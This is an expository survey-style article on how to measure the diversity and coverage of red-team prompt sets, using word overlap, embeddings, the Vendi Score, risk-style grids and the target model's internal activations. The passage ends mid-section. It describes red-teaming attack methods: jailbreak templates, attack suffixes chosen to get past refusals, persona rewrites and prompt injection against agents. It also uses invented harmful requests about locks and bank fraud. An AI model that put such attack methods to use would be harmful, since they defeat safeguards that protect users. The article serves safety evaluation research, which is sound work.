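# Measuring the diversity of red-team prompts by the target model's activations and dictionary features

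## Red-team prompt sets and what happens inside the model that reads them

Red-teaming means testing a language model by trying to make it misbehave. People or programs write prompts that might draw out something harmful, such as abuse, private data or instructions for a crime. They send these prompts to the model being tested, called the target model, and a human or automatic judge decides which replies count as failures. Developers use collections of these prompts, called red-team prompt sets, to look for faults before release and to compare models.

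A red-team set can contain thousands of prompts and still test only a few things. Researchers therefore measure its diversity, mostly from the prompts' wording or from embeddings, which are vectors that a separate model computes for each whole prompt. A newer approach counts the distinct patterns that the prompts produce inside the target model. This approach is appealing because two prompts that look different may cause much the same computation in the target, in which case the second tests little that the first did not. It is less clear whether counting internal patterns reliably detects this overlap, partly because nobody has a complete list of the patterns a model can produce.

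### What the size of a set hides

Automation made large sets easy to produce. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, had one language model write half a million questions, put them to a 280-billion-parameter chatbot, and used a classifier to flag offensive replies. The classifier flagged the replies to 18,444 questions, or 3.7 per cent. They then trained the question-writing model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for questions that drew offensive replies, and the rate of offensive replies rose above 40 per cent. But 78 per cent of the new questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?" The rate alone could not show that training had settled on a single weak spot.

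The reward is the likely cause. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, argue that once a few prompts work, training that rewards only success reinforces those few, and nothing pushes the process towards untried ones. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, reports the same narrowing in newer models, with a defending model that trains alongside the attacker. Over three runs, the attacker's success rate against the original defender rose by 58 to 81 percentage points, while the average distance between its attacks on the same behaviour fell to 0.61–0.63 of the starting value. The fall was not steady, and in two runs the attacks spread out before they narrowed. The experiment was small, with one pair of models and 26 test behaviours. Tava measured the distances with an external embedding, so they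 show that the texts became more alike but not what happened inside the defender.

Repetition is a simpler problem in published benchmarks. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) compared every pair of prompts within two widely used sets, AdvBench and HarmBench. At a similarity threshold of 0.95, more than 45 per cent of AdvBench's 520 prompts had a near-identical partner. At 0.85, only about 11 per cent, or roughly 57 prompts, had no partner, compared with nearly 94 per cent in an equally large sample of maths problems. HarmBench had much less repetition, with 16 per cent of its prompts duplicated at 0.85, though the figure for a maths sample of the same size was only 3.5 per cent. A model that refuses one of ten near-copies will probably refuse the other nine, so the score records ten refusals on evidence for about one. Golchin and Wetter acknowledge that there is no generally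 accepted threshold for "near-identical", and similar text does not prove that the target handles two prompts alike. Even so, AdvBench clearly contains fewer than 520 separate tests.

The attack success rate, the fraction of attacks that the judge counts as successful, gives no information about attacks that nobody tried. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats the rate as an estimate of a probability that depends on which harmful goals the testers sample, what they count as success and the conditions under which they attack. A rate of 40 per cent on questions about invisibility is therefore an estimate only for questions about invisibility.

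### Three meanings of diversity

The word "diversity" covers at least three properties, and an invented set of six prompts helps to keep them apart:

- A: "How do I open a locked door without the key?"
- B: "Tell me a way to get past a door lock when I have no key."
- C: prompt A in German.
- D: "Write a story in which a burglar explains how she opens a locked door."
- E: "Write an email that pretends to come from someone's bank."
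- F: "How do I bake bread without yeast?"

Differences in wording are the easiest to see. B repeats little of A's phrasing, and C shares no words with A. F asks about bread, yet it shares four words with A ("how", "do", "I" and "without"), as many as B does.

A, B and C are the same request, while E is a request for help with a fraud. D is harder to classify because it requests the same information as A, but as part of a story, so two people sorting prompts by hand could reasonably put it in different categories. Hong and colleagues allow for part of this by scoring a text's form and meaning separately.

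Processing is varied when the target model's internal state differs from prompt to prompt in ways that affect the reply. The model may process B almost exactly as it processes A. It may process C differently if safety training was less effective in German. D could matter a good deal if the fictional frame weakens whatever usually produces a refusal. Which prompts add something to A therefore depends on which kind of variety is meant. All five add new wording. E and F, and arguably D, add a new request, though F is harmless and so of no use to a red-teamer. Finding out which prompts add varied processing requires looking inside the model.

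### Diversity against coverage

Diversity, in any of these senses, is how different the prompts are from one another. Coverage is the share of items on a stated list that the prompts reach, so unlike diversity, it requires a denominator, which is the number of items on the list.

Suppose a tester lists ten kinds of harmful request, including getting past locks and impersonating a bank. Prompt A covers one of the ten. B, C and D add no new kinds, and E adds a second. F makes the set more diverse but covers nothing on the list. A set with little diversity can also cover the whole list. A thousand copies of A, plus one prompt for each of the other nine kinds, would do so, although the average distance between two prompts in that set is under 2 per cent of the maximum. Hong and colleagues found in practice that a small set of dissimilar prompts can score as diverse and still fail to span the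 attacks that work.

*AutoPI* (2026), a method for testing AI agents by prompt injection (planting instructions in material that the agent processes), reports both coverage and the average difference between attacks. Coverage counts the techniques from a fixed taxonomy that successful attacks use. The average difference compares the technique sets of pairs of successful attacks, and is 0 if every attack uses the same techniques and 1 if no two attacks share any. *AutoPI* compares attackers at equal sample sizes because coverage grows with the number of successes, and any count of distinct items reached needs the same precaution.

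The choice of list matters at least as much. The first 500 successful attacks in *AutoRedClaw* (2026), another system for attacking agents, reach all 9 of its risk categories and all 12 of its attack strategies. Coverage is lower when the list is the 108 possible pairs of category and strategy. The same attacks reach more than 95 pairs (about 88 per cent) when they start from the agent's internal state and more than 65 (about 60 per cent) when they start from its surroundings.

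### Tokens, layers and activations

To build such a list from the target model itself, one needs units inside the model to put on it. A language model cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, layer i adds two vectors to the one it receives at each token:

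r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

Here a(i) comes from an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and m(i) comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Researchers call the running total r the residual stream. An activation is the vector that a layer produces at one token, either in the residual stream or inside the MLP.

A prompt of 12 tokens in a model with 32 layers gives 12 residual-stream activations at each layer, or 384 in all, whereas an external embedding would give one vector. Anyone comparing prompts by their activations has to pick a layer and decide how to combine the tokens, and practice differs. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet because they expected to find abstract concepts there. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao,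 Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4.

### Why neurons make poor units

Counting the neurons that a prompt set activates can understate its diversity, because one neuron (a single coordinate of the vector inside an MLP) often responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. If a prompt set contained a Korean question and a forged citation, both could activate that neuron, which would be counted only once.

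One explanation for mixed neurons, which respond to several kinds of text, is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. Bricken and colleagues also show that mixed neurons can lower a model's loss without superposition. For example, a model might have a single on-off neuron and read four equally common kinds of text, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron is on for just one kind, the model predicts that kind perfectly and gives the other three tokens equal probability the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron is on for two kinds, the model always splits its prediction equally between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training favours the mixed neuron because its loss is lower.

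Neurons may still be useful units of analysis, however. Arora and colleagues traced which units drive a model's choice between singular and plural verbs, and found that about 200 MLP neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, as compactly as learned features did. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many features from transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but imitate an MLP's computation, are essentially neurons, though it notes that learned features score as more interpretable on standard tests. These results seem compatible, because a group of neurons can explain a narrow behaviour well even if each neuron is hard to interpret alone. Counting what a prompt set has activated, though, relies on units that are individually meaningful.

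### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on a model's activations in order to get such units. It has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list of numbers z, the sparse code, in which nearly all entries are zero. The decoder tries to rebuild x from z. In the standard version that Gao and colleagues use as their baseline,

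z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Vz + b

where training sets the matrices W and V and the offsets b and c, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z is a feature, each column of V is the direction that the feature adds to the rebuilt activation, and the full list of features is the dictionary. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, which measures how much of the activation the features don't reconstruct. The second term penalizes the sum of the entries of z.

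To see what the penalty does, suppose the activation x is (1.2, 1.6), the offset b is zero, and the dictionary holds three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The codes (1.2, 1.6, 0) and (0, 0, 2) both rebuild x exactly. The penalty is 2.8λ for the first code, which has two active features, and 2λ for the second, which has one, so training moves towards the second. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trade-off in setting λ, in which a higher value makes codes sparser and easier to interpret, but they lose information and reconstruct the activation less well.

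Gao and colleagues prefer a variant, Top-K, that keeps the k largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero. It needs no penalty, so the loss is the squared error alone. This also avoids the penalty's shrinking of every active feature towards zero. The choice affects feature counts, because a Top-K dictionary uses the same number of features for every token, whereas in the penalised version the number varies with the text.

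Dictionaries can be very large. Bricken and colleagues split 512 neurons into 4,096 features in the dictionary they studied most closely. The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained has about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 are active on an average token. To name a feature, researchers usually collect the texts that activate it most and ask a language model what those texts share (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025, *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*). These labels can be misleading. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that responds at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but the much broader label "stop" still earned a high score.

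A count also needs an activation threshold, the strength above which a feature counts as active. *Less is Enough* (2026), for example, fixes one threshold and measures coverage over the features relevant to a task. C might add less to A than its wording suggests, since Templeton and colleagues found many features that respond to the same concept in several languages. They also found features that respond both to insecure code and to abstract discussion of security flaws, which is some reason to expect overlap between A and D despite the story. Both findings come from one model, and neither shows how the features for locks and burglars behave. F, which is about bread and yeast, probably activates features that no question about locks does, so it may well add more to A than D does if the count covers the whole dictionary, but it should add next to nothing if the count covers only features typical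 of harmful requests.

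## Diversity measured from the text or an external embedding

The usual measures of diversity count shared words or compare external embeddings. They don't use the target model, although researchers often apply them only to the prompts that succeeded against a target.

### Shared words and phrases

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. The simplest measure, distinct-n, is a ratio:

distinct-n = number of different n-grams in the set / total number of n-grams in the set

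*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) describes n-gram diversity as a standard metric in language processing. A value of 1 means no n-gram occurs twice, and a value near 0 means the prompts repeat one another heavily.

In the invented set, prompt A (opening a locked door without the key) has 10 words and its paraphrase B has 15. They use 20 different words in total, so distinct-1 is 20/25, or 0.80. A and the bread question F use 13 different words out of 17, for a score of 0.76. The two versions of the same request therefore score as more diverse than the questions about locks and bread. Longer n-grams make this worse. A and B share no two-word sequence, so their distinct-2 is 1, the highest possible value, while A and F share "how do" and "do I" and score 0.87.

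Comparing A with each of the other prompts shows the problem. Overlap is the number of words two prompts share divided by the number of distinct words in the pair. The German version used for C is "Wie öffne ich eine verschlossene Tür ohne den Schlüssel?"

| Prompt compared with A | Shared words | Different words in the pair | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (paraphrase) | 4 | 20 | 0.20 |
| C (German) | 0 | 19 | 0 |
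| D (burglar story) | 4 | 18 | 0.22 |
| E (bank email) | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| F (bread) | 4 | 13 | 0.31 |

F is closest to A because English questions share words like "how", "do" and "I" regardless of topic. Leaving out such common words would put B ahead of F, since only B shares "door" and "key" with A. It would not move C closer to A, though C is the same request, and C overlaps with A no more than the fraudulent email does.

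Self-BLEU is the word-based measure that red-teamers use most. It builds on BLEU, a score from machine translation that measures how far the n-grams of one text also occur in a group of reference texts. For a set V, each text t takes a turn against all the others:

Self-BLEU(V) = average over t in V of BLEU(t, V without t)

A lower Self-BLEU means a more diverse set, so many papers report 1 − Self-BLEU. Self-BLEU has the same weakness as distinct-n because it also depends on matching words.

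### Sets of different sizes

Self-BLEU tends to rise as a set grows, even if the new prompts are no more alike than the old ones, because each prompt has more texts to match. For example, if only single words are counted, 4 of A's 10 words occur elsewhere in the set when F is the only other prompt. Adding B brings the number to 7, and adding D brings it to 8. Distinct-n also drifts towards lower diversity, because every new prompt adds to the total number of words but a shrinking share of those words are new.

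The drift is a practical problem because one attack method may find fifty successful prompts and another five thousand. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, deal with it by comparing subsets of equal size. Their method fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next prompts, so different runs end with different numbers of successes. They define

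Self-BLEU(k)(V) = average of Self-BLEU(W) over all subsets W of V that contain k texts

and estimate it from 100 random subsets. Perez and colleagues had earlier scored a single random subset, which estimates the same quantity with more noise. Fixing k removes any credit for finding more attacks, so the number of successes needs separate treatment. Lee and colleagues handle this by searching for as many successes as possible while keeping Self-BLEU(k) below a limit.

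### Distance between embeddings

If φ(x) is the embedding of prompt x, the cosine similarity of two prompts is

cos(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′) / (‖φ(x)‖ ‖φ(x′)‖)

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The mean pairwise distance of a set is 1 minus the average cosine over all pairs of different prompts. Unlike Self-BLEU, this average has no built-in drift with the size of the set, though a small sample gives a noisier estimate.

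Measured diversity depends on which texts are paired. *AutoRed* (Diao, Mou and colleagues, 2025) used a small embedding model, MiniLM, to measure how far attacks lie from their seed prompts (the plain harmful requests they started from) and from one another. GPTFuzzer, which wraps requests in jailbreak templates, scored 0.908 for distance from the seeds but only 0.652 for distance among its own attacks. CodeChameleon, which hides requests in code, scored 0.745 and 0.291. Diao and colleagues attribute low scores like CodeChameleon's largely to templates and fixed patterns of alteration. Using one template for every request can move all the prompts far from their seeds while leaving them close to one another.

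*PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite harmful prompts from the viewpoint of an invented person, with 1 − Self-BLEU on single words as the main diversity score. Averaged over six target models, a fixed "political strategist" persona raised the attack success rate by 37 per cent over the baseline method but lowered the diversity score from 0.592 to 0.553, since all the prompts drew on the same persona. The embedding distance from the seeds stayed about the same, which Deng and colleagues read as confirmation that the attacks were still novel. Each attack may well be new relative to its seed, but GPTFuzzer's scores are a reason not to infer that the attacks differ from one another. Generating a new persona for each prompt gave higher diversity scores, 0.632 for expert red-teamer personas and 0.670 for ordinary-user personas.

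### The Vendi Score

Friedman and Dieng took their measure from ecology, where the exponential of the entropy of species' shares gives an effective number of species. For n prompts, the calculation starts from an n × n matrix K that holds the similarity of every pair, with 1 for each prompt's similarity to itself. The similarity function must be one that never gives K a negative eigenvalue. If λ₁, …, λₙ are the eigenvalues of K/n, then

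Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The eigenvalues add up to 1, so they can serve as the species' shares. If all the prompts are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0, and the score is 1. If no two prompts have anything in common, every eigenvalue is 1/n and the score is n. A score of 7 therefore means the set is as diverse as seven completely dissimilar prompts. Since the score cannot exceed n, comparing sets of different sizes again requires subsamples of equal size.

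For two prompts with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. If s is the word overlap given above, A and B count as 1.96 prompts, and A and F count as 1.91. The formula does not correct for a poor similarity measure. If A and B had a similarity of 1 and each had a similarity of 0 with F, the three prompts together would count as 1.89.

The Vendi Score is more sensitive than an average distance to the number of distinct groups in a set when that number is already large. Suppose a set consists of m equally large groups, with identical prompts inside each group and nothing in common between groups. The average dissimilarity over all pairs, including each prompt's pairing with itself, is 1 − 1/m. Going from 10 groups to 20 raises this average only from 0.90 to 0.95, while the Vendi Score doubles from 10 to 20.

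The Vendi Score also depends on whether properties vary independently. Friedman and Dieng show this with coloured shapes, but the same applies to requests and framings. Suppose two prompts have similarity 1 if they share both request and framing, 0.5 if they share one, and 0 if they share neither. One set has two direct questions about locks and two stories about bank fraud. Another has a direct question and a story about each subject. The average dissimilarity is 0.5 for both sets, but the Vendi Score is 2 for the first and about 2.83 for the second, which is the more thorough test because it covers all four combinations of request and framing.

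However, rare prompts hardly affect the score. The earlier set, with a thousand copies of A and one prompt for each of nine other kinds of harmful request, covers all ten kinds but has a Vendi Score of only about 1.07 if prompts of different kinds have zero similarity.

Computing the eigenvalues takes time proportional to n³ in general. If the similarity is a product of embeddings with d numbers each, the time falls to about d²n, which makes large sets manageable.

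### Rewarding an attacker for diversity

These scores have also been used as training targets. Hong and colleagues rewarded their attacking model for prompts with low Self-BLEU and low cosine similarity against everything it had already written. Rewarding low Self-BLEU alone also increased the embedding diversity, so the two kinds of measure were partly related in their experiments. They scored diversity over the prompts whose replies a classifier marked as toxic, and some of those marks look wrong. One harmless question, about the most important thing a child can do for a parent, received a muddled but polite refusal that the classifier gave an 85 per cent chance of being toxic. Some of the measured diversity may therefore come from classifier errors.

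Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiveR-CT*, found that the cosine bonus hardly falls when an attacker with a long history repeats an unusual prompt. Suppose the attacker has written 1,000 prompts and finds a new one whose similarity to each of them is 0.1. Repeating it 16 times raises its average similarity to the whole history only to 0.114. They instead average over only the 16 most similar earlier prompts, so after 16 repeats the average is 1 and the bonus is at its minimum. They also require only that replies pass a harmfulness threshold, rather than giving more reward for more harmful replies.

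They scored successful attacks on a small GPT-2 chatbot in four ways, and higher values mean more diversity in every column. The Vendi Scores are all below 1, which the original formula does not allow, so they must have been rescaled.

| Attacker | Success rate | Self-BLEU diversity | Vendi, n-grams | Mean embedding distance | Vendi, embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for success only | 0.885 | 0.037 | 0.004 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
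| Curiosity-driven | 0.868 | 0.570 | 0.526 | 0.360 | 0.076 |
| DiveR-CT | 0.869 | 0.746 | 0.728 | 0.378 | 0.110 |
| DiveR-CT, lower threshold | 0.686 | 0.834 | 0.964 | 0.391 | 0.123 |
| Same, compared with whole history | 0.692 | 0.792 | 0.896 | 0.411 | 0.117 |

All four measures detect the attacker that collapsed onto a few prompts, but they are less consistent on the size of smaller differences. At the same success rate, the Vendi Score is 45 per cent higher for DiveR-CT than for the curiosity-driven attacker, while the mean distance is 5 per cent higher, though both are computed from sentence embeddings.

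The last two attackers differ only in the bonus. Comparing each prompt with the whole history effectively rewards average distance directly, and it produced the highest average distance in the table but lowered the other three scores. This is consistent with an attacker raising the score it is rewarded for without becoming more varied in other respects. The evidence is weak, though, because the differences are small compared with the variation between three training runs, particularly for the embedding-based Vendi Score.

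### Attack styles and risk categories

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, object more broadly that prompts can be far apart in wording or embedding and still target the same harm with the same style of attack. They replace the distance with a grid of 154 cells, which crosses 14 risk categories, such as privacy or non-violent crimes, with 11 attack styles, such as role play, misspellings or a straightforward request. The model Llama Guard 3 judges the risk category and how harmful the reply is, and a general-purpose language model judges the style. Each cell keeps the prompt that drew the most harmful reply. Coverage is the share of cells that contain a prompt, and the QD-Score is the sum of the harmfulness scores (each between 0 and 1) over all cells.

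Wang and colleagues use the same grid for training. They ask an attacking model for a prompt in a particular cell, then reward it based on how likely the prompt is to belong in that cell and how harmful the reply is. Four attackers divide the styles among them, and each cell has a separate store of past prompts so that common attacks don't crowd out rare ones.

Against three target models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the grid method covered 96 to 98 per cent of the cells. GFlowNets, a competing method that keeps a prompt for further training only if its wording and embedding are far enough from those of stored prompts, covered 74 to 80 per cent. Reinforcement learning with no reward for diversity covered 58 to 68 per cent. On Llama 3.1 8B, the QD-Scores were 102.2 for the grid method and 80.2 for GFlowNets. Both scores come to about 0.7 per filled cell, so almost all of the gain came from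 filling more cells, not from more harmful replies within them.

The results support the objection only in part. Filtering by embedding left between a fifth and a quarter of the cells empty. But GFlowNets covered 12 to 17 percentage points more than plain reinforcement learning, which suggests that pursuing distance adds some variety in style and category, although the two methods differ in other ways too. The comparison also favours the grid method, because only that method trained on the grid that defines the score. Wang and colleagues had a different model judge the styles again, and their method still had the highest QD-Score on all three targets. That check reduces the risk of a biased judge, but the grid may still happen to suit the method. Their main comparison gives no Self-BLEU or embedding scores for the same prompts, so readers cannot tell from it how often those scores would rank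 the attackers differently.

A grid also misses some differences between prompts. Its category of non-violent crimes, for example, includes both theft and fraud. If the judge classifies A as a request for help with a burglary, then A, B and the bank email E all fall into one cell, for straightforward requests about non-violent crime. C probably does too, unless the judge counts German as an "uncommon dialect". Only D, the burglar story, would add a cell. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that other lists of styles would change the scores.

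### What a better embedding would repair

A good multilingual sentence embedding should correct most of the errors in the word-overlap table. Developers train such models to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings, including translations, so B and C should both be close to A, and F should be far from it. An embedding model trained only on English might still place C too far from A.

D's position is less certain because D shares its subject with A and its form with other requests for stories. Its position depends on which of these the embedding model's training made more prominent. A model trained to match questions with relevant documents might put D close to A because both are about locked doors. That training would not reflect whether a fictional frame makes this particular target less likely to refuse.

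A better embedding could hide a weakness in the target. If it treats C as a near-duplicate of A, a tester would discard C, even if the target's safety training was weaker in German. A better embedding also doesn't help with F, which is harmless but still raises the average distance. For this kind of reason, Friedman and Dieng advise pairing their score with a separate measure of quality.

### Why testers use these measures anyway

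Text-based measures take little compute, because counting n-grams requires no model and an embedding model needs to process each prompt only once. Very low measured diversity, as in Perez and colleagues' questions about invisibility, is good evidence that a set is repetitive, but high diversity is weaker evidence that the tests are varied, since paraphrases and translations can produce it.

Text and embedding measures also work when the target is closed. Lee and colleagues assume that the tester sees only the target's replies, as is usual for anyone outside the company that built it. Deng and colleagues could apply one diversity score to attacks on open Qwen models and on closed models from OpenAI and Google, and Wang and colleagues could send prompts written for Gemma to GPT-5-Chat without needing its activations. A fixed prompt set gets the same text score whichever model it is meant to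 test. This makes results easy to compare across models, but the score cannot reflect whether C is redundant for one target and exposes a new weakness in another.

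## Counting clusters and directions in the target model's activations

The simplest way to measure diversity inside the target model is to group its activations. A tester runs every prompt through the model, keeps one activation vector per prompt, and counts how many groups the prompts fall into. The standard algorithm for this grouping is k-means, which places k centres among a collection of vectors, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its assigned vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing.

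Running k-means on the prompt set itself would tell the tester very little, because it finds k clusters in almost any set, however repetitive. The centres have to come from some other collection of prompts. With M centres in place,

cluster coverage = number of centres nearest to at least one prompt in the set / M

In the invented set, A, B and C might share a nearest centre, while D and E each have a different one. F is also assigned to a centre, even if no prompt in the reference collection involved bread, because every activation has a nearest centre, however far away it is.

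TensorFuzz coverage, a criterion used to test smaller neural networks, sets a distance between clusters and counts the clusters that form. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies it to four language models, and the results depend heavily on the distance. For Gemma-2-27B, with a distance of 1,000, the attention-layer activations of 1,500 ordinary requests formed 65,116 clusters over the model's 46 blocks (a block is one attention layer plus one MLP), close to the maximum of 69,000. Nearly every prompt had a cluster to itself in every block, so adding 500 paraphrases raised the count by 31 per cent, almost as much as adding 500 attacks (32 per cent). For the much smaller OPT-125M, with a distance of 5, the same requests formed only 156 clusters, and paraphrases raised the count by 28 per cent while attacks raised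 it by 84 per cent.

### Layer, token and number of clusters

Zhou and colleagues also ran k-means on Llama-2-7B-Chat's activations for 200 ordinary requests, 200 paraphrases of them, 200 harmful requests of the kind the model refuses, and 200 harmful requests with an attack suffix. The suffix is a string that an algorithm chose to get past the refusal. In block 4, harmful requests with and without a suffix fell into the same cluster. They separated in later blocks, and by the last block each kind had its own cluster. The ordinary requests and their paraphrases stayed together throughout.

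The choice of layer can therefore determine whether a disguised request counts as a repeat of the plain one. D might look like a repeat of A in an early layer but new in a late one. The oddness of the attack suffixes probably doesn't explain by itself why k-means separates them in later layers, since they were just as odd in block 4.

Results also depend on whether the activations come from the attention layers or the MLPs. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that exceed an activation threshold on at least one prompt. Zhou and colleagues compared how much coverage grew when they added 500 attacks and when they added 500 paraphrases. On Llama-2, the difference was 15.67 percentage points in the attention layers and 2.16 in the MLPs. The difference was also larger in the attention layers in the other three models.

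They took these measurements at the last token of the prompt. In such a model, each token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's activations can reflect the whole request. The difference between attacks and paraphrases shrank in the three larger models when they measured at tokens in the model's reply. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) instead averages over all the tokens, which gives a steadier vector, but in a long prompt this could dilute a short phrase that changes the reply.

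The number of clusters determines how different two prompts must be to count separately. In the Llama-2 experiment, the clusters were so broad that all the ordinary requests counted as one. With thousands of clusters, A and B might count separately just because A ends in a question mark and B in a full stop. The activations don't determine the right number, so a tester can raise or lower the score by changing it.

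### How RACC builds its list

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose the most developed version of this idea for red-team prompts in *RACC* (Representation-Aware Coverage Criteria). They sample 100 harmful prompts evenly across a benchmark's harm categories as a calibration set, run them through the target, and record an activation h(x) for each prompt x at layers 15 to 18 of 32. They calculate a score for each layer separately, and the final score is the average of the four. They do not specify which token the activation comes from, although Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that this could matter.

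The next step is principal component analysis. It subtracts the average calibration activation μ₀ and finds the direction along which the 100 activations vary most. Then it finds the direction at right angles to the first that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Wei and colleagues keep 64 directions, v₁ to v₆₄. The position of any prompt along direction j is

fⱼ(x) = vⱼ · (h(x) − μ₀)

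so each prompt becomes a list of 64 numbers, f(x). Finally, they run k-means on the lists for the calibration prompts to get 32 centres, an average of about three calibration prompts per centre.

The 64 directions that Wei and colleagues call "safety features" are principal components, not features of a sparse autoencoder. They come from only 100 prompts, and they are not sparse, since nearly every prompt has a nonzero position along all 64. The label "safety" may also mislead, because all 100 calibration prompts are harmful. The analysis therefore finds the main ways in which harmful prompts differ from one another, which may not be what separates them from harmless ones. In one model, Wei and colleagues found that the prompts farthest along five of the directions covered subjects such as weapons, self-harm and harassment at work. Since 100 activations with their average subtracted can span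 at most 99 directions, keeping 64 probably retains a good deal of minor variation unrelated to harm.

### The six criteria

Two of RACC's criteria show how the rest work. For a prompt set T, Safety Feature Coverage (SFC) is the share of directions along which at least one prompt passes a threshold ε, which Wei and colleagues set to 5:

SFC(T) = |{ j : fⱼ(x) > ε for some x in T }| / 64

Semantic Cluster Coverage (SCC) is the cluster coverage defined above, with distances measured between the lists of 64 numbers:

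SCC(T) = |{ m : centre m is the nearest to f(x) for some x in T }| / 32

Two more criteria treat each direction separately. Top-K Feature Coverage counts the directions that are among the two strongest for some prompt, and Feature Intensity Coverage divides each direction's range into ten bins and counts the bins that the set reaches. The last two criteria are Pairwise Concept Coverage, which counts pairs of directions that pass a threshold of 2.5 in the same prompt, and Cluster Boundary Coverage, which counts the clusters that have at least one prompt more than 8 units from the centre.

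A small example with two directions and three centres, at (6, 0), (3, 6) and (0, −6), shows how SFC and SCC work on the invented set. The positions are also invented.

| Prompt | Position on direction 1 | Position on direction 2 | Directions above 5 | Nearest centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (lock question) | 6 | 1 | 1 | (6, 0) |
| B (paraphrase) | 6 | 2 | 1 | (6, 0) |
| C (German) | 4 | 1 | none | (6, 0) |
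| D (burglar story) | 4 | 6 | 2 | (3, 6) |
| E (bank email) | 1 | −6 | none | (0, −6) |
| F (bread) | 1 | 1 | none | (6, 0) |

A and D alone bring SFC to 2/2, so no further prompt can raise it. B and C add nothing to either score, as a tester would hope. E adds nothing to SFC even though it lies as far along direction 2 as D, because it has the opposite sign. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, since reversing vⱼ describes the same axis, so whether D or E counts depends on which sign the calculation happens to return. Wei and colleagues describe fⱼ as a magnitude, but their formula keeps the sign. SCC does count E, but it also places F, the bread question, in the same cluster as A, because F is slightly nearer to that centre than to the others.

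### Tests against neuron counts

Wei and colleagues tested RACC on three chat models of about 7 billion parameters: Vicuna, Llama-2 and Qwen-2.5. The prompts came from SorryBench, which has over 400 harmful prompts in 44 categories, and from the toxic part of ORBench, which has thousands in 10 categories. They started with a plain suite of prompts and enlarged it by the same amount in four ways: with more prompts from the same benchmark (plain expansion), with paraphrases written by Vicuna, with harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset, and with prompts that had succeeded as attacks.

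The table compares the six RACC criteria with five older criteria based on neurons, which include neuron coverage, TensorFuzz coverage, and counts of the neurons, or combinations of neurons, that are most active on at least one prompt. Each figure is the percentage change from the plain suite, averaged over the criteria in the group and over the three models.

| Addition to the plain suite | RACC, SorryBench | Neuron criteria, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neuron criteria, ORBench |
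|---|---|---|---|---|
| More prompts from the benchmark | +5.82% | +8.75% | +11.02% | +7.90% |
| Paraphrases | +1.74% | +7.77% | +6.74% | +21.65% |
| Harmless prompts | +0.76% | +21.56% | +2.68% | +43.26% |
| Successful attacks | +7.67% | +9.60% | +17.89% | +12.89% |

The clearest difference is in the row for harmless prompts. When Wei and colleagues replaced part of the SorryBench suite with harmless prompts without changing its size, RACC fell by 4.90 per cent and the neuron average rose by 16.76 per cent. A tester who used the neuron average to improve a red-team set would end up adding questions like F.

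Wei and colleagues call the neuron average misleading for this reason. It may be right as a measure of general diversity, since a model presumably processes a question about bread differently from one about burglary. RACC is more useful for red-teaming because its list covers only the ways in which harmful prompts vary. On Qwen with ORBench, the plain suite had reached only about two-thirds of the 32 clusters, and the harmless prompts still reached no new ones, so their low score there was not simply due to a lack of unreached clusters.

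Alpaca's everyday instructions are an easy test, however, because most of them are far from any harmful subject. Harmless prompts on harmful subjects are harder to screen out. In a case study on Vicuna, Wei and colleagues looked for the ORBench prompt that increased each criterion most. The top prompt for Pairwise Concept Coverage was "Can you explain your approach to protecting user data from hackers?", which passed the threshold on 24 directions and so covered 276 pairs of directions. ORBench classifies this prompt as a harmful request, but few red-teamers would want it to add so much to the coverage score.

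### Paraphrases and successful attacks

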